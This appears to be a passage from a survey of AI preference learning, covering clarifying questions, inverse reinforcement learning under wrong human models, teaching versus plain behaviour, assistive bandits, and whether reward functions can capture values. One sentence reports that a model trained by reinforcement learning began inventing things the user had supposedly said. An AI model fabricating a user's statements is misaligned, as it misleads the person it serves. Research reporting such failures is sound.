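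A well-phrased question can still be about something unimportant. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, therefore reward what the questions achieve. They take a detailed description of a photograph, hide between 1 and 15 of its details, and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request for an image. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description but answers only what it asks. It then writes its own description, and its reward is

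(hidden details in the final description) / (all hidden details)

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 290 such requests and tested it on 78 others. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. Without questions it recovered about 14 per cent both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking questions rather than from better guessing.

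Pranav and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, a person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions for as long as they wanted.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
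| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The similarity gains roughly doubled, although they were small on a scale that runs up to 1. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but the questions and replies were longer. This is the best evidence so far that practice on simulated users can teach a model to question real ones. The study did not test whether the model can stop at the right point, because it kept asking until the person wanted to stop, up to a limit of 15 questions. In simulations where the model decided when to stop, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

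The choice of reward seems to matter a great deal. Bose and colleagues rewarded their model only for its final response, which provided little information about which questions had helped, and the model ended up asking a fixed list of questions. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B on shopping with a reward for ranking the right product highly in few turns. Its accuracy rose only from 15.2 to 23.6 per cent, but the share of conversations in which it was confidently wrong fell from 53.0 to 18.8 per cent. This fall matters because an assistant that can detect its own uncertainty can at least warn the person before buying anything.

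### What simulated users leave untested

A language model played the user in most of these experiments, which makes it possible to run thousands of conversations. Dai and colleagues found that three of their assistants identified the right product about as often with real shoppers (40.9 per cent of the time) as with simulated ones (42.0 per cent). But the real shoppers were describing tasks they had already completed, so the comparison could not cover people with only a vague idea of what they want. Dai and colleagues also found that the scores changed noticeably when they changed how the simulated user's intentions develop.

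Simulated users can also be too agreeable. CAPE's test users answered briefly and volunteered nothing. When Bose and colleagues tried more talkative ones, the model they had trained by reinforcement learning began to make up things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated user went along with this, whereas a real person would probably have objected.

Simulated users also differed from real people in their patience. Pranav and colleagues randomly chose how many questions a simulated user would tolerate, regardless of how useful the questions were. Real participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had said what mattered. Training with impatient simulated users gave no clear advantage, even when the assistant was tested with other impatient simulated users. None of these experiments followed an agent through a person's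 ordinary working day, when a question might interrupt something more important or wait an hour for a reply.

Most simulated users also have a complete set of preferences before the conversation starts. Hyk and Saisubramanian instructed their simulated user never to invent a preference outside its profile. Real people form some of their preferences while they answer. In Blair and colleagues' orchard study, a third of the participants went back to explain the recordings again after the model suggested other features to consider. Tests on simulated users with fixed profiles can't show whether such suggestions help people work out what they think or lead them to adopt the model's ideas.

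## What happens when the person's answers mislead?

Every method so far interprets a person's behaviour or answers through a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, more answers can make the robot more confident in the wrong reward function. The person may also be teaching when the robot thinks they are not, or may not yet know what they want. Even someone with settled tastes may answer differently if the robot rewords its question.

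### A wrong model of how people choose

Someone walks to a café and finds it closed. A robot that assumes they knew the opening hours will conclude that they just wanted a walk. Steinhardt and Evans use this example to show how IRL can go wrong when the robot misjudges what a person knew. The robot can also misjudge which actions were available to the person or what they were planning.

In another example, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. The algorithm first used a standard model of rational choice, which implies that someone who valued the paper would start at once, so after six days of waiting it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned only to about where it had started, because the algorithm attributed the whole episode to randomness. With a second model,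 which allowed for people giving too much weight to the present, the algorithm never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Accurate predictions do not rule out this kind of mistake. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict fewer days correctly.

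*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the harm from people's irrationality with the harm from modelling it wrongly. When the robot knew what kind of irrationality it was dealing with, irrational behaviour sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming that the person's choices were Boltzmann-rational did far more damage. For example, a person who does not look far ahead may head for a poor reward nearby without noticing a better one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice then concludes that the poor reward must be nearly as good as the better one.

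The robot can do even worse when it is mistaken about which options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the flashier of two packages because they have no way to judge the cheaper one, and the robot concludes that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks to the robot like the worst possible one under their true reward function, so its estimate shifts strongly towards the opposite reward. Some mistakes about options do less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure what the options were can choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

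No model of people will ever be perfect, so a lot depends on how much damage a small error does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error can lead to a very large mistake about the reward. But their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. They also prove a more hopeful result:

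average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is the divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption, but many natural biases seem to satisfy it.

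Hong and colleagues had ten people play a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed they played well misjudged where they were trying to land. As Hong and colleagues made the robot's model of the players more realistic, the robot's error shrank steadily.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the robot is wrong about the person's discount factor, or about how actions change the world, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 from the true one, however small the error.

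Suppose a reward function gives 900 points for entering the kitchen and takes away 1,000 for leaving one step later. For someone with a discount factor γ of 0.90, going in and out is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so these rewards have no effect on what they do. With γ = 0.91, the same trip is worth −10, which outweighs a coffee worth 1. A robot whose estimate of γ is off by 0.01 can therefore infer a very different reward function from the same behaviour.

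Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that the data fit only one reward function, and for measuring error by the distance between parameters. Two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. These criticisms are fair, but the pessimistic theorems allow for every possible reward function, including ones with enormous numbers that cancel, whereas Hong and colleagues' robots had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A designer can rule out strange reward functions in advance, as Skalse and Abate note, but must avoid ruling out the true one.

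Some errors are harmless. If the robot knows exactly how often the person takes each action, getting α wrong in the Boltzmann formula only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But a robot that overestimates α will be overconfident after seeing the person choose coffee just once. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similarly reassuring result for people who are slightly mistaken about their task. If a reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as that function would.

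A designer could also have the robot learn the person's biases along with the reward function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a proof that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to tell the two apart. For example, a coffee lover who chooses well acts the same as a coffee hater who always picks the worst option. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, which rules out the coffee hater explanation but still allows for mistakes.

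### Expecting a teacher who isn't there

A robot can also be wrong about whether the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is not teaching is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it is not allowed, both take the pavement.

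Suppose the two possibilities start out equally likely, and the person takes the pavement. A robot that expects plain behaviour gives a probability of 0.67 that the grass is forbidden, while a robot that expects teaching is certain of it. To see how much reward each mistake loses, suppose that crossing the grass earns a reward of 1 if it is allowed and −2 if it is not, going round earns 0, and asking first lowers the reward by 0.1. The robot that expects plain behaviour will then ask whenever it sees the person take the pavement, and the robot that expects teaching never will.

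| Person | Robot | Robot's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Expects teaching | 0.50 |
| Teaches | Expects plain behaviour | 0.45 |
| Does not teach | Expects plain behaviour | 0.425 |
| Does not teach | Expects teaching | 0.25 |

The robot loses 0.05 when it expects plain behaviour from a teacher, because it asks some unnecessary questions. The loss rises to 0.175 when it expects teaching from someone who isn't teaching, because it treats a random choice as a message and goes round grass it could have crossed.

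Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs rank in this order, possibly with ties, in every game where the person and robot share a reward. With a teacher, the robot designed for teachers does best by definition. A robot that expects plain behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with anyone else in the table, because the teacher has adapted to that robot. With a person who is not teaching, the robot that expects plain behaviour does best.

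They then tested both robots on routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. As the theory predicts, expecting teaching from people who were just doing the task was the worse mistake. The robot that expected teaching also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. Part of the reason is that only 70 per cent of these teachers fitted the teaching model better than the plain one. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent but was still higher than the other robot's, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

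Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers better did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better predictions can even make inference worse. In a version with cups, coffee lovers take a blue cup twice and a white one once, while tea lovers take a white cup twice and a green one four times. The robot assumes the two tastes are equally common. Its two candidate models are both right about coffee lovers but differ on tea lovers.

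| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a tea lover takes white | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance that a tea lover takes green | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Belief in "tea lover" after a white cup | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Probability given to all nine correct tastes | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model 1 matches the tea lovers exactly and gives the nine choices four times the probability that Model 2 does. Model 2 is still better at working out who likes what, because its mistake happens to offset the robot's mistake about how common tea lovers are. Improving one part of a robot's model can therefore make its conclusions worse if another part is still wrong.

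Assuming that people are teaching can still help a robot. The pragmatic listeners in the mushroom experiment learned more from people's instructions than literal listeners did, and most participants in Malik and colleagues' pilot preferred the robot that expected teaching. But the results above are a good reason for a robot to treat what people do as ordinary behaviour by default, until there is evidence that they teach in the way its model assumes. Milli and Dragan suggest working on robots that people find easier to teach.

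### People who are still finding out

Someone who has never tried green tea can't say whether they like it. The *assistive multi-armed bandit* models a robot helping such a person choose among several options, such as drinks. Each option has an average reward that neither the person nor the robot knows. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to carry out, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees the suggestions but never the rewards.

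If the person already knows what they like and only makes random slips, helping is easy. The robot can serve whatever they have suggested most often, and its total expected regret over any number of rounds is at most

Σ (μ\* − μᵢ) / (√f\* − √fᵢ)²

The sum runs over the worse options. μ\* is the average reward of the best option and f\* is how often the person suggests it, while μᵢ and fᵢ are the same quantities for option i. If a coffee lover asks for coffee 73 per cent of the time and tea the rest, and the right drink is worth 1 more than the wrong one, the robot's total loss over all time is equivalent to serving the wrong drink about nine times.

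The same robot can fail badly with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose a person knows that coffee is worth 0.6 to them and tries tea, which gives them a reward of 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise. If the first cup gives 0, their average for tea is 0, so they go back to coffee and never ask for tea again. The robot copies them, and they miss out on an average of 0.2 per cup indefinitely.

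A better robot occasionally serves each drink whatever the person asks for, but at longer and longer intervals. Otherwise, it serves the person's most common suggestion. If the person most often suggests whatever has been best on average so far, the pair's average regret per round shrinks to zero. The robot makes up for the person's reluctance to experiment and filters out their random slips. However, people sometimes get tea when they asked for coffee, and the model counts this only as a possible loss of reward, not as an annoyance in itself.

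People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a drink after a good cup and switches after a bad one never settles on one drink. But each suggestion they make shows the robot whether the last cup was good, so the robot can track how often each drink is good, and the pair's regret grows only with the logarithm of time. To choose the best of 16 drinks with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, any robot needs the person's suggestions to provide at least 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8 bits of information about which drink is best.

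The bandit still assumes that the person has a fixed taste to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution because people can also change what they value. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology on preferences that people form as they choose. After making a choice, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

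Suppose a person has no preference between coffee and tea, picks coffee on the first morning, and grows to like it. After three coffees, the kitchen robot has a belief of 0.95 that they are a coffee lover. This may be true by then, but if they had picked tea on the first morning, the robot could have become just as sure of the opposite. If the robot had started by asking "Would you like a coffee?", its question might have caused the preference it then learned.

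Kanwal and Tran report that choices change preferences mostly when those preferences are already weak or uncertain. This limits the problem, because a question about coffee probably won't change a devoted tea drinker's preference. But the questions with the most information gain are often about things the person has never considered, and answering those is most likely to change what the person prefers.

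### A question can change the answer

People are more willing to accept a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die, even when the numbers are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that people's expressed preferences depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The order of the questions also affects people's answers.

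Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to bring people's answers closer to the model that the algorithm uses to interpret them. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people prefer whichever clip of behaviour collects more reward, but people may instead prefer the clip with better decisions. If one car picks up a coin while driving away from its destination and another drives straight towards the destination, the first may collect more reward during the clip even though the second makes better decisions.

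Participants first learned exactly how many points everything in a simple driving game was worth, so the experimenters could change how people judged the clips without changing the goal.

| What the experimenters did | Shift towards judging by reward collected | Shift towards judging by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant score beside each clip | Significant | Significant |
| Trained people to judge this way | Significant | Significant |
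| Trained people on one game and questioned them on another | Significant | None |
| Changed only the question | Small but significant | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The two alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly shifted people towards another. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten. The tests also compared individual answers rather than people, so a few unusual participants could have had a large effect.

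In most cases, the algorithm also learned better reward functions from the steered answers. The main exception was when people were trained to judge by reward collected. Their answers fitted the model better, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward function from such answers.

Rewording the question is a sensible way to reduce the first problem in this section, since changing a question is sometimes easier than finding the right model of the person. It differs from an agent steering its own learning because the designers chose the wording to make answers more accurate, not to make the goal easier. But outside an experiment, nobody knows the true reward function, so it is hard to check that a new wording has changed only how people express their wishes. Naming one feature in a question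 has a similar drawback, because people may stop weighing it against the other features.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately asking a person in more than one way. For example, someone asked about outcomes might say that winning the lottery is better than losing, but say that buying the ticket was a mistake when asked about the decision. A robot can learn more from both answers than from either alone, if it knows which question each one answers.

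### Can a reward function hold what people value?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a reward function is the wrong kind of object to represent what people value. This objection would apply even if everyone answered perfectly.

A reward that depends only on the present state and action can't easily express the wish to keep a promise, because whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier. A designer can add the promise to the state, as with the subtasks in Qian and colleagues' system, but only after realising that it matters.

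Some values also can't be traded off against each other. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better, but they may not find them equally good either. If they did, a free plane ticket would be enough to settle the choice, and it would not be. A reward function gives each option a number, so it must rank one higher or treat them as equal. A robot that learns from such a person will interpret their hesitation as a tie or as random error, and may then confidently choose for them.

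Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences come from reasons and values, so a list of preferences gives little guidance in new situations. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should aim to meet standards for a good assistant that everyone affected has agreed on. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help them think through a hard choice without making it for them, and refuse to harm others. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) also criticises AI developers for using preferences in place of values, a habit it traces to economics.

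Much of reward learning remains useful despite this objection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that learning a reward function is reasonable for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against price. Making coffee is surely another such task. For broader tasks, they point to alternatives that keep several separate scores, or a range instead of a single number, so that a robot can recognise when no option is best. Their ideal assistant would still have to learn what each user prefers, so it would need many of the same methods for asking and listening. They also credit Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with the principle that an assistant should not presume to be certain.

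Replacing preferences with negotiated standards for an AI's role has difficulties too. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) accepts that preference data cannot capture hard choices, but points out that role standards can also produce them. An assistant that should be both honest and kind may face a choice between the two that its role does not settle. The paper also expects learning from preferences to remain important, partly because there is so much data on what people do. *Position* (2026) agrees that preferences are the wrong target but doubts that negotiation is the answer, because people with harmful values could write those values into the agreement. It proposes a minimum standard that nobody can negotiate away, even though this would overrule many of people's actual preferences.
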